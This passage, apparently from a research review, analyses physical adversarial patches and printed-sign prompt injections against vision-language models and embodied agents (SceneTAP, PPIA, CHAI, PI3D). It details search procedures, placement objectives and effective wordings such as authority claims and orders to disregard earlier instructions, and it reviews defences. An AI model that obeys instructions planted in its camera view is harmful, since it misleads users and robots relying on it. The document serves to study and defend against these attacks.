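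### Surfaces in place of a plausibility score

A drone carrying a printed pattern is conspicuous, and nothing in that objective discourages it. Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, also optimised a pattern, but allowed it only on surfaces that the camera can see. They attacked a classifier that looks into a cargo trailer and reports whether it is empty, partly full or full. They had white-box access and worked entirely with simulated scenes. To place the patch in a scene, the program:

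1. casts many rays from the camera into the trailer;
2. records the points where the rays hit a wall, the floor or the cargo;
3. discards points on surfaces that are too small or that the camera sees at a grazing angle;
4. picks one of the remaining points at random as an anchor and lays the patch flat there.

The program then renders the scene, calculates how each colour in the patch affects the classifier, adjusts the pattern, and repeats with a new scene and anchor. It never optimises the position. In the general objective, the four steps define the allowed set A, there is no penalty P, and the program optimises the pattern for its average effect over A, as in EOT.

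The rays ensure that the patch is attached to something and that the camera can see its anchor point. The filters mainly make the attack more effective, since a patch on a small or steeply angled surface would cover few pixels. None of the steps checks whether a brightly coloured poster belongs in a trailer. Nder and Hedna acknowledge that larger patches with more contrast tend to work better but are easier for inspectors to notice. A surface rule can therefore replace only the part of a plausibility score that penalises floating objects. The same applies to signs with text, such as those in SceneTAP and PPIA.

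The optimised patches made the classifier classify an empty trailer as full in 85% of cases and a full trailer as empty in 30%. For comparison, Nder and Hedna also optimised patches by pasting them into finished images with the right perspective but without shadows, reflected light or occlusion. Those patches succeeded in 27% and 10% of cases, respectively. The researchers did not test a printed patch or compare their patches with an ordinary poster. The classifier might mistake any poster on the floor of an empty trailer for cargo, so the 85% may overstate the effect of the optimisation.

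### When a search for position is worth its price

Position can matter a lot when the pattern is fixed. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at thousands of positions on ImageNet photographs. One patch that covers 5% of the image misled ResNet-50 39% of the time at a random position, but 84% of the images had at least one position where it worked. A simple rule, which puts the patch where a separate model most confidently sees an object, raised the rate to only 46%, far below the 84% that trying every tested position would reach. However, these patches are image overlays that may cover the object itself, and a real patch often couldn't go in the best place.

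Choosing the position usually helps less when the attacker also optimises the pattern. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested this on small images of everyday objects. Against an ordinary classifier, patches fixed at random positions already succeeded every time. Against a classifier trained to resist such patches, letting the patch move during the optimisation raised the error rate from 60.9% to 63.3%. Checking four directions at each step required five times as many passes through the network.

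Those random attacks had 33 attempts per image, though, so they already amounted to a crude search for position. On road signs, using random starting positions instead of one fixed position raised an ordinary classifier's error rate from 12.5% to 95.4%. Letting the patch also move raised it only a little further, to 98.8%.

Rao and colleagues also measured how much the search helps a defender. Under the strongest attack, training on patches that moved gave an error rate of 45%, compared with 63% for training on randomly placed ones. With equal computation, random placement did better, giving 36% against 57% for the full search. A defender with limited computing power may therefore do better to use it on optimising the patterns than on the search. Neither kind of training reduced accuracy on clean images.

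Sometimes the search only confirms a simple rule for placement. When Komkov and Petiushko let the position of their sticker on the hat vary, it always moved to the lowest position allowed, so they placed it there.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu and Hu, CVPR 2025) provides the strongest evidence against searching for a placement. Liu and Hu attacked models that find an object in a three-dimensional scan from a written description, so the result applies only indirectly to models that interpret camera images. They used about 200 scenes to slightly alter the shape of an everyday object so that it would also mislead a model in new scenes. They placed it by a simple rule, on the detected plane nearest the target and aligned with the target's centre. The object lowered the accuracy of one model, EDA, from 85.8% to 20.6% on descriptions of objects that were the only ones of their kind in the scene.

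According to the supplement to *Seeing is Not Believing*, optimising the location as well lowered the accuracy only slightly further, to 20.4%. That took 7.9 hours for each of 200 scenes, or about 1,580 hours, compared with 9.4 hours in total for the rule. Location did have some effect, since EDA's accuracy over all descriptions was 16.0% with the object where the rule put it and 18.4% at a random place far from the target. The rule, which uses the target's known position, had already provided most of the benefit.

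Searching for a position is most worthwhile when the attacker can't change the pattern and only a few places work. It is hard to justify for an object meant to work in many scenes, because the attacker has to repeat the search in each one.

Several recent attacks search briefly for a good position before fully optimising the pattern. *InfraPatch* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, tries up to five random positions for ten steps each and continues from the most promising. This adds at most 40 steps to an optimisation of 300. *InfraQR* (2026) instead tests positions along the edge of the image with a plain grey square, then optimises the pattern where the square disrupted the model most. If pattern and position interact as strongly as they do on faces, a short trial with the real pattern should be a better guide than a grey square. *IAP* (2025) also chooses the position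 first, but takes into account how noticeable the patch would be there.

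## Printed signs placed by image region: SceneTAP and PPIA

A sign with words on it can mislead a multimodal language model even when the model reads every letter correctly, whereas a patch on a face or a trailer wall works by causing a recognition error. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the sign's effect as an error of authority, in which the system treats a description of its surroundings as a command. Better recognition doesn't correct that error, and may help the attacker by making the sign easier to read.

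Printed words can mislead a model with false information or with instructions. In a typographic attack, the words give false information. For example, someone writes "juice" on a bottle of water, and the model answers that the bottle contains juice. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark of 99 models, in which such text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Printed instructions are a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into material that the model was only supposed to examine.

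Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separate noticing an instruction from obeying it. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, always putting a printed note in the same spot, and asked three models to plan a robot's next move. Twenty different notes succeeded in 27% of trials on GPT-4o, 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note without an instruction never changed the result in the attacker's favour. The success rate breaks down as:

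success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or 27%. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52%) but complied less often when it did (56%), and Qwen was low on both (24% and 21%). The equation is true almost by definition, since nearly every successful trial included a mention, and a model may notice a note without mentioning it. It still usefully divides the attacker's problem, because the place and angle of a sign mainly affect whether the model can read it, while the wording mainly affects whether the model complies. With the place fixed, notes containing a claim of authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command, while notes that resembled ordinary labels never succeeded.

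### SceneTAP: a wrong answer on a suitable surface

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) use written words to give a vision model false information. The attacker knows the picture, the question the model will receive and the correct answer, and wants the model to give a wrong answer written in the scene.

One experiment tested whether placement matters by putting a fixed wrong answer at points 10 pixels apart across two pictures. At each point, it measured how far the model's score for the wrong answer exceeded its score for the right one. The text had the most effect near the object the question was about. For example, a false colour worked best beside the towel whose colour the model had to name. In another trial, on 100 picture-question pairs, words that suited both the question and the scene worked best.

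SceneTAP turns these observations into a procedure:

1. GPT-4o examines the picture, chooses a plausible wrong answer and shortens it to between one and three words.
2. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions and numbers them.
3. GPT-4o picks a numbered region close to the object in question.
4. GPT-4o reviews the plan and moves the text if it is too far away or on a surface where people don't normally write, such as grass, water or skin.
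5. An image generator draws the words in the chosen region, following a short caption that GPT-4o wrote.

The supplement to *SceneTAP* (2025) adds a size rule to the second step. The program discards a region if the largest rectangle that fits inside it is less than a twelfth of the picture's width or height, or a fifteenth for driving scenes.

In SceneTAP, the allowed set A from the general objective is a list of numbered regions, and the plausibility penalty P is a written request to the planner. SceneTAP never queries the model under attack, so it can't measure how well a placement works and try another if the first fails.

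Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP) on edited images. The table gives the average attack success rate. The column for images without added text shows how often the models answered wrongly without the attack.

| Type of question | No added text | Text in the centre | Text in the margin | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 12% | 29% | 26% | 44% |
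| Open-ended | 47% | 48% | 47% | 62% |

SceneTAP therefore adds 32 points for questions with two options and 15 points for open-ended ones. For GPT-4o, the average over all six sets of questions rose from 16% to 34%, but the increase was uneven. On naming objects it went from 0.2% to only 7.8%, and on driving questions from 47% to 73%. (The published results for MiniGPT-v2 are identical on two different tasks, probably through a copying error, so the averages may be slightly off.)

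When the planner refined its placements to make them more natural, the success rate on LLaVA fell slightly but stayed above the rate for text in the centre. Drawing the words with the image generator then raised the success rate again.

The evidence that the text looks natural is weaker. GPT-4o scored each image on ten criteria, such as matching light, correct perspective and a surface where text would normally appear, and gave one point for each criterion met. SceneTAP's averages ranged from 4.7 to 6.1, compared with at most 3.3 for text in the centre or margin. But GPT-4o had also planned SceneTAP's placements, using instructions that overlap with the criteria, yet the images still failed about half of them on average.

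For the physical test, Cao and colleagues printed the words for four scenes, attached them in the planned positions and photographed the scenes again. They show how four models replied to the original, edited and rephotographed pictures. The printed words could still mislead models, including GPT-4o, but four selected cases don't give a success rate. The test also didn't examine the effect of camera movement, because the new photographs were meant to reproduce the original scenes.

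### PPIA: an instruction for an unknown question

An attacker who leaves a sign in a corridor usually doesn't know what a passing user will ask. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, therefore use an instruction that should work whatever the question is. They call the method PPIA, for physical prompt injection attack. Their objective is:

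maximise over t:  E_q [ L( f( x ⊕ t, q ), y* ) ]

Here t is the text, x ⊕ t is the scene with the text in it, q is the user's question and y* is the output the attacker wants. L is higher when the model's output is closer to y*. The average is over questions, whereas EOT and the general objective average over views.

The attacker can't query the deployed system but knows its name. A language model writes about 100 candidate instructions that mention this name. A program pastes each one, on an object such as a paper bag, into pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. An open model then tries to read it, and the program calculates:

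score = (1/K) · Σ_j Σ_b [ −log p( w_b | the words before it, picture j ) ]

K is the number of pictures, w_b is the b-th word or part of a word in the instruction, and p is the probability the open model gives it. A low score means the text is easy to read. The inner sum isn't divided by the length of the text, so shorter instructions also tend to score lower. The score doesn't measure compliance, although candidates with lower scores tended to have higher success rates on the ten models.

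To choose a place, PPIA uses the image encoder of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text. The encoder divides a picture into square patches and gives each an attention weight, which is roughly how much that patch contributes to the encoder's summary of the picture. PPIA averages the weights over T video frames and takes the highest:

A(s) = (1/T) · Σ_t A_t(s),  s* = the patch s in Ω with the largest A(s)

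Ω is the set of patches where somebody could put an object, so it excludes the sky and the middle of a road. It has the same role as the allowed set in the general objective.

In a physical test, Ling and colleagues put the same object in three places. The success rate was 70% in the place with the least attention, 82% in the next and 87% in the one with the most. Three places are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that the choice of place makes a moderate difference. When the researchers kept the place fixed and compared three instructions, the hardest to read never worked.

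The headline success rate of "up to 98%" comes from tests in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces. Ling and colleagues tested three GPT-4 models, three early Gemini models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and two sizes of Llama 3.2, all now several generations old. Each of the ten models answered questions, planned tasks and made navigation decisions in both simulators, for a total of 60 combinations of model, task and simulator. The success rate was 98% in 16 of these and averaged about 80% over all 60. Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%.

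Ling and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target word appears in the output, so it would count even if the model quoted the sign and then rejected it. The main results also lack a baseline with no sign, which matters for navigation because a target word such as "stop" can be a legitimate answer.

On a small camera-equipped vehicle, the success rate in navigation was between 80% and 98% for the six models tested. Further tests varied the view, and the table gives their success rates in percent for four of the models.

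| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Facing the camera | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 82 | 36 | 93 | 69 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 89 | 28 | 98 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92 | 76 | 17 | 95 | 82 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81 | 50 | 5 | 67 | 53 | 3 |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, but their results support this only up to about 45 degrees. At 60 degrees, the success rate falls to between 3% and 31% for the six models.

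Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, found much lower rates when they photographed printed instructions through smart glasses. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 26% of cases at 1 m and in none at 2.5 m. Among newer models, the rate over the same distances fell from 67% to 29% for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 41% to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 14% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4. The signs and tasks differed from PPIA's, and the definition of success was stricter. In the exit-sign test, for example, the model had to give the wrong direction without attributing it to the printed text.

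### CHAI: choosing words and colours

*CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), allows for a choice of sign position in its general formula, but its experiments optimise only the sign's wording and the colours of its letters and background.

In CHAI, a language model proposes short phrases and uses the target model's responses to propose more. A second search combines these phrases with colours. It samples combinations, keeps the ones that work on the most pictures and then samples more often from similar combinations. CHAI therefore needs many queries to the target model, unlike SceneTAP and PPIA.

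In simulated drone landing, driving and vehicle tracking, CHAI misled GPT-4o and the open model InternVL in most cases. It did better than SceneTAP on every task, partly because it uses feedback and SceneTAP doesn't. Printed signs also misled the models on a small robot vehicle, in a large majority of trials with GPT-4o and about half with InternVL. The wording of the signs generally mattered more than their colour, but good colours also improved the results.

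Burbano and colleagues also compared signs optimised for one picture with signs optimised for several. In the landing task, the single-picture signs succeeded in 84% of cases on the pictures used for the search but only 48% on new ones. The signs optimised for several pictures succeeded in 73% and 71%, respectively. Like printed patterns, readable words can therefore be tuned too closely to one picture.

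### Signs that a robot should heed

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. When Samarakoon and colleagues used a text detector to cover all writing, none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. Instructing the model to ignore text was less reliable, and 7% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. But a robot that can't read also misses medicine labels, exit signs and road closure signs.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the resulting problem trust boundary confusion, in which a system may follow a sign it should ignore or ignore one it should follow. For example, a wet-paint warning should override a user's request to move a freshly painted toy, but an instruction on a nearby artwork should not. The model receives both as text in the same camera image, with nothing to prove who put them there.

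Chang and colleagues' defence divides the decision between three calls to the same model:

- The observation step lists any text or symbols in the image that might contain an instruction.
- The judgment step compares this list with the user's request and safety rules for the setting, and labels the sign helpful or misleading.
- The execution step follows the sign if it is helpful, and otherwise follows the user.

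For five of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the resulting plan moved towards what the sign called for.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, defended | Helpful, no defence | Helpful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 0.7 | 65.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 98.0 |
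| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |

Most of the improvement is in following helpful signs, because the undefended models rarely followed misleading ones in this test. A simple filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading sign but also every helpful one. The observation step alone was worse than no defence for some models. It raised the rate at which Gemini followed misleading signs from 5.5% to 36%, presumably because it drew the model's attention to the text without assessing what the text said.

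The defence is much weaker against pixel perturbations. When Chang and colleagues optimised these with white-box access, 34% to 56% of the misleading attacks still succeeded, whereas JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 8% or less. This fits the survey's distinction between errors of authority and errors of recognition, which need different defences.

These tests used image overlays, with text of a standard size in the bottom right corner, so they don't measure the effects of distance or angle. The main tests involved editing pictures, and the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request to leave the picture unchanged. Chang and colleagues demonstrated the wet-paint and artwork cases on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The undefended system made both mistakes and the defended one made neither, but these are single demonstrations. The defended system also makes three model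 calls instead of one, which may be too slow for driving.

False warnings are harder to catch, because the judgment step checks whether a sign makes sense in its setting, and an attacker's "road closed" sign makes as much sense as a real one. Samarakoon and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a second call checks the plan against the user's command. It reduced the attack success rate on Gemini from 29% to 3%, and the remaining failures were mostly notes presented as safety notices or technical updates. Checking a warning against other evidence, such as whether the road ahead is visibly blocked, would help in some cases. But looking at a toy can't confirm that its paint is dry, so the cautious response to a wet paint sign is to heed it and ask the user.

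### From a region to a place in the world

SceneTAP and PPIA both choose a region of a picture, which doesn't determine the sign's pose. By the size formula, a sign facing a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels fills a square region 150 pixels wide if it is 0.25 m wide and 1 m away, 0.5 m wide and 2 m away, or 1 m wide and 4 m away. If the camera moves half a metre closer, the three signs become 300, 200 and 171 pixels wide. The region doesn't determine the tilt either, because a wide sign turned away from the camera can cover much the same pixels as a narrow one facing it. If the camera then moves to one side, the tilted sign may become unreadable.

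SceneTAP avoids part of this problem by putting the words on an existing surface, which fixes their depth, tilt and support. But the planner doesn't calculate any of these, so it can't predict how large or slanted the words will look from the next camera position. *SceneTAP* acknowledges in its supplement that the method is less suited to scenes with few writable surfaces, such as natural landscapes.

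PPIA is also less reliable when the camera moves. It averages the attention each patch of the picture receives across frames, but a patch that shows a doorway in one frame may show a bare wall in the next. The highest average may therefore identify a part of the picture that often receives attention, perhaps the centre, rather than a particular place in the street. A patch can also include both a nearby post and a wall far behind it, so it does not determine where the object should stand. The attacker then has to choose the position and angle by hand or search all six pose numbers directly, as PI3D does.

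## A sign placed anywhere in a room or street: PI3D

Li and Chen state the pose problem most directly. In PI3D (prompt injection in 3D environments), the attacker first chooses the words on a sign, then looks for a position and orientation at which a multimodal language model will follow them. The attack targets robots, cars and headsets that send camera images to the model and rely on its description of their surroundings. In one example, a whiteboard on a suburban street carries an instruction to call the scene a library. A device that accepts this answer will plan its next steps for a library instead of a street.

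The attacker can enter the space, photograph it, put objects there and write on them, but doesn't need the model's internals.

### One frame, one answer and a penalty

For a sign with text φ (phi) in pose Θ, the attacker maximises:

J(Θ, φ) = Y(Θ, φ) − λ · V(Θ)

The program takes one camera frame with the sign in it and queries the model about the frame. Y is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. V is the plausibility penalty, between 0 and 1, and Li and Chen set its weight λ to 0.3. This objective is the general one for placement attacks, without the average over camera views.

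A multimodal language model acts as a critic and gives the placement a score S from 0 to 100. The penalty is V = 1 − S/100. The critic's input is the picture, the sign's position, rotation and size as numbers, and a list of ten criteria. Some criteria concern support and contact, such as whether the sign floats, obeys gravity or cuts through a wall. Others concern its size and rotation, and whether its lighting, shadows and perspective match the scene. The score also depends on whether the sign looks like a solid object or a flat picture pasted on top.

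None of the ten criteria covers whether people would normally put such a sign there or whether a passer-by would find the words strange, so a whiteboard fixed squarely to a garden fence could score very well. AdvDreamer's scoring instructions also omit both questions.

Because its weight is below 1, this penalty can't make the search rank a placement that fails above one that misleads the model. In one of Li and Chen's examples, a sign hovering in a living room scored 20 but still misled the model, so its objective is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76.

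### Four proposals and a memory

A language model does most of the searching. For each camera frame, PI3D goes through these steps:

1. A planner model looks at the frame and proposes four placements, each with a position, a rotation and a size. Its instructions ask for different walls, heights and distances, and forbid placements behind the camera.
2. The program converts each pose from the camera's coordinates to fixed coordinates for the whole scene.
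3. It compares the pose with the placements in its memory.
4. If the memory holds little that is similar, the program puts the sign in that pose, queries the models for Y and V, and stores the result.
5. Otherwise, it estimates Y and V from the stored results.
6. It selects the proposal with the highest J.

The comparison in step 3 uses a similarity kernel, a function that is 1 for identical poses and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

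K_i = exp( −d_p² / σ_p² − d_r² / σ_θ² )

Here d_p is the distance between the proposed position and remembered position i, and d_r is the angle between their orientations. The tolerances σ_p = 0.3 m and σ_θ = 30° determine how quickly the similarity falls. The program adds up K_i over the whole memory and treats the pose as new if the total W is below a threshold τ (tau) of 0.2. For a familiar pose, it takes averages weighted by similarity:

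Ŷ = Σ K_i Y_i / W,  V̂ = Σ K_i V_i / W,  Ĵ = Ŷ − λ · V̂

Suppose the memory holds two placements near a new proposal. One misled the model, had a penalty of 0.2, and lies 0.15 m and 15 degrees away. The other failed, had a penalty of 0.6, and lies 0.45 m and 30 degrees away. Their similarities to the proposal are:

- for the success, exp(−0.5² − 0.5²) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607
- for the failure, exp(−1.5² − 1²) = exp(−3.25) ≈ 0.039

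The total is about 0.645, above 0.2, so the program makes no new query. It estimates Ŷ as 0.607 / 0.645 ≈ 0.94 and V̂ as (0.607 × 0.2 + 0.039 × 0.6) / 0.645 ≈ 0.22. The estimated objective is 0.94 − 0.3 × 0.22, or about 0.87. If the memory held only the failure, the total would be 0.039, so the program would test the new pose.

When the memory holds just one neighbour, dividing by W makes the estimate equal to that neighbour's result, even if the similarity only just reaches the threshold. Two signs with the same orientation are similar enough at distances of up to 38 cm. A single success would therefore produce an estimate of certain success 38 cm to the side, even if a lamp there hid half the sign.

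More seriously, the memory records the sign's pose but not the camera's. By the size formula, a sign looks a third as wide from 6 m as from 2 m, yet a success recorded at 2 m still counts fully when the camera is 6 m away. As the camera moves and the memory fills up, the estimate becomes a rough average over the views the program happened to test. The kernel also ignores the sign's size, although the planner chooses that too.

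These weaknesses matter little in practice because PI3D rarely uses the memory. It made an average of 3.87 critic calls per search, compared with 4 when it tested every proposal, so it estimated only about one proposal in 30. Halving or doubling the tolerances or the threshold changed the success rate by at most 1.2 points. Li and Chen also compared the estimates with full tests, which gave an average success of 0.65 (estimated at 0.62) and an average penalty of 0.31 (estimated at 0.24). The averages are close, but they don't show whether the estimates rank individual placements correctly.

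The number of proposals has a much larger effect. On 30 frames per scene, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the critic and GPT-4o-mini as the model under test, the success rate was 60% with two proposals, 65% with three, 91% with four and 86% with five. If each proposal had the same independent chance of success, 65% with three would imply about 75% with four, not 91%. The planner may propose better placements when it has to find four, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

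Four guesses are still very few for a search over six numbers. The sticker attack on faces needed hundreds of queries to choose three numbers. PI3D can probably manage with four because the planner can already predict roughly where signs hang, and because readable text can work from many places. Its main advantage over SceneTAP is that it can test placements on a model and reject the ones that fail.

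### Results along two camera routes

Li and Chen built their tests in the Unity game engine, using detailed models of an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. The camera followed two kinds of route. The robot route has 50 stops along straight segments, and at each stop the camera takes a picture in eight evenly spaced directions. The human route is a recording of a person moving freely through the scene. Each route has 400 frames.

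Li and Chen used one model as the critic during the search and a different one as the evaluator afterwards, so that no model evaluated the results of a search it had guided. The evaluator described the scene, which determined whether the attack had succeeded, and also rated plausibility.

*Extended to Reality* compares PI3D with two simpler methods. Single-Placement accepts the critic model's first proposal. Iterative-Plausibility revises one placement up to four times, following the critic's comments on its realism. The table gives success rates from the paper's first version, in percent, averaged over the three scenes.

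| Critic and evaluator | Route | Single-Placement | Iterative-Plausibility | PI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | Robot | 61.1 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | Human | 64.1 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Robot | 39.1 | 56.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human | 47.0 | 55.5 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robot | 38.5 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
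| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human | 34.4 | 57.0 | 67.0 |

PI3D has the highest success rate in every row, and its rate varies little with the type of route. Its lead over Iterative-Plausibility ranges from 1 to 21 points, and most of the 21-point lead comes from one scene. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, PI3D succeeded in 69% of cases on the robot route through the neighbourhood, compared with 13% for Iterative-Plausibility. In the office and the home, the two methods were within 4 points of each other. With GPT-5 as the critic, PI3D was clearly ahead in all three scenes.

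The comparison favours PI3D because it is the only one of the three methods that chooses placements by whether the text misleads the model. Its advantage probably comes mostly from trying four varied places and checking the result, since it seldom uses its memory. A useful further baseline would test four random positions on walls and posts in the same way.

With GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack's success rate on the human route was 85% in the office, 64% in the neighbourhood and 51% in the home. That is more variation than Li and Chen suggest when they conclude that the attack's effectiveness doesn't depend on the complexity of the scene.

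These percentages also can't be the share of all 400 frames in which a single sign misled the model. On the robot route, even a camera with a 120-degree field of view would see the centre of any one sign in at most three of the eight directions. The percentages must exclude frames without a sign in view or combine several placements, so they don't measure how much of a robot's journey one sign would affect.

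J scores a single frame, so it does not reward a sign for staying readable as the camera moves along a route. Li and Chen suggest that PI3D still works when the camera moves because the planner tends to choose walls and signposts, which stay visible from many angles. That is plausible, but the objective does not ensure that the planner chooses such places.

### Wording and the plausibility weight

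The first version of PI3D counted an answer as a success if it described the scene wrongly and contained a keyword from the sign. A later version uses a language model to sort answers into four groups: those that obey the sign, those that shift the description towards its meaning, those that only report its text, and those that show no effect. Unlike PPIA's keyword test, this method doesn't count just quoting the sign as a success.

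The later version also compares three styles of text, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. A direct order to disregard earlier instructions succeeded in 66.9% of cases, and text written as the start of a new task succeeded in 62.1%. Text that hinted at the false scene without giving an instruction still succeeded in 44.6%, so PI3D is partly a typographic attack.

The result for hints differs from the robot tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, where notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The user's request probably explains much of the difference. In the robot tests, the user named a basket or gave a sorting rule, so a misleading label contradicted the request. Li and Chen always asked an open question about what the model could see, so a false hint contradicted only the rest of the picture.

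The user's wording can affect whether the same sign works. When Samarakoon and colleagues replaced a simple command with a full sorting rule, the success rate of their notes rose from 19% to 32% on GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the rule stated explicitly, some of the notes could rewrite it. PI3D's results for one question may therefore not hold for a device that asks the model for directions or the next step in a task.

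Li and Chen also varied the plausibility weight:

| λ | Success rate (%) | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.3 | 63.7 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.1 | 76.1 |
| 1.0 | 59.5 | 78.6 |

The selection rule can hardly produce this pattern, although it looks like the expected trade-off. If the program has tested all four proposals, every Y is 0 or 1. A proposal that works then beats one that doesn't at any λ in the table, except for exact ties at λ = 1, and the program picks the most plausible proposal that works. Changing λ can affect the choice only if at least one Y is estimated, because an estimated Y can be a fraction.

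At the average of 3.87 critic calls, at most 13% of searches include an estimate. Each of those searches would have to gain about 57 points to raise the overall plausibility score by 7.4 points. Unless the program used its memory far more often in this experiment, the differences must have another cause, such as chance variation in the planner's proposals.

### How believable the placements look

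Using a language model as the critic creates a risk because the critic and the victim both read the sign. Words that can make one model label an office as a library might also make another give the placement a better score.

Li and Chen checked for this by having GPT-4o-mini score the same object in the same poses, changing only the text on it. The average plausibility score over 150 images was 78.6 with the attacker's text, 81.3 with neutral text of the same length, and 74.0 with no text. The attacker's text therefore doesn't seem to inflate the score compared with neutral text. But the blank object scored about 7 points lower than the one with neutral text, even though the poses were the same. That difference is about as large as the whole effect of λ in the table above, so a change of a few points may have nothing to do with pose.

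Twelve people also rated the realism of the placements in a set of 270 images, with ten frames for each combination of three methods, three scenes and three pairs of models. Each rater saw the same number of images from each method, in random order. On a scale from 1 (completely artificial) to 7 (perfectly realistic), PI3D averaged 4.63, compared with 3.70 for Single-Placement and 3.89 for Iterative-Plausibility.

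PI3D's average realism rating was 0.9 points higher than Single-Placement's, or about half a standard deviation, judging by the spread of ratings in the first version of the study. PI3D's average was between "neutral" and "somewhat realistic". None of the 270 images showed an ordinary sign placed by a scene designer, so we can't tell how much of what still looks artificial comes from the sign's pose and how much from the rendering.

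The human ratings support the model's overall ranking of the three methods, but not the gaps between their scores. In the first version's results, the evaluators' average score was 53 for Single-Placement, 61 for Iterative-Plausibility and 69 for PI3D, which puts Iterative-Plausibility about halfway between the other two. The human raters put it only a fifth of the way from Single-Placement to PI3D. Iterative-Plausibility follows the critic's comments most closely, so its placements may be tuned partly to language models' judgments rather than people's.

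Li and Chen gave the raters the same ten criteria as the critic, so the study tests whether people and models agree about physical realism. It doesn't test whether a passerby would notice the sign, read it and take it down, which may be the more likely way for the attack to fail because the attacker's words are in plain language.

### From the simulator to real rooms

Li and Chen tested PI3D in the real world by photographing an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. For each photograph, GPT-4o-mini described where to put the sign, for example on the wall behind a lamp. A person then wrote the text on a real object, put it there and photographed the scene again. The later version of the paper reports success rates of 55.8% and 52.3% for the two evaluator models, down from 64.8% and 60.6% in the first version.

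These results show that handwritten or printed text on a real object can work about half the time. They provide little evidence about the search over poses, because a phrase such as "behind the lamp" identifies only a region, much as SceneTAP's numbered regions do, and the person placing the sign decides the exact height, distance and angle. This placement doesn't use the similarity kernel or the memory. To test the search physically, an experimenter would have to place the sign at the chosen pose, using measurements, and compare it with signs in other poses on the same wall.

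The first version's sample also had only 36 separate photographs among its 216 frames. Li and Chen made the other frames by editing each photograph in five ways, such as darkening and rotating it or blurring and brightening it. These edits test whether the attack still works in a poor picture, but they don't show the sign from a new distance or angle.

Motion blur especially affects small text. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels turns at 60 degrees per second and exposes each frame for a sixtieth of a second. The image then shifts by about 10 pixels during the exposure. If a line of ten characters spans a half-metre sign, that shift is two thirds of a character's width at 2 m and more than a full character's width at 4 m. A moving device may therefore be unable to read a sign that it can read easily once it stops.

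The smart-glasses study by Li and colleagues shows more clearly how much the view matters, because it varies one factor at a time. Averaged over 12 models, the success rate fell from 27% at 1 m to 13% at 2.5 m. Viewing the sign from 45 degrees to the side lowered it only from 22% to 19%, and dim light from 22% to 20%. Signs worked 28% of the time in the upper part of the scene and 23% in the lower part. The size formula helps explain why distance mattered more than angle. Moving from 1 m to 2.5 m shrinks letters to 40% of their width and height, whereas a 45-degree turn narrows them to about 71% and barely changes their height.

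If the same pattern holds for PI3D, the distance it chooses probably matters more than its fine adjustments to the angle. An attacker could then get much of the benefit without a search by using larger letters.

The models Li and Chen tested are also older than those in use in late 2026, and researchers will soon be unable to repeat the experiments on them. *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, cites company documentation that lists 1 June 2026 as the model's shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5 release.

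Newer models are not necessarily safe. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing visual injections work much less well on leading commercial models when the goal is seriously harmful behaviour. But the paper's own attack, which adapts its images to the model's responses, succeeded in more than 47% of cases on GPT-5.5. That attack didn't involve placing signs in rooms, so the figure isn't an updated success rate for PI3D.

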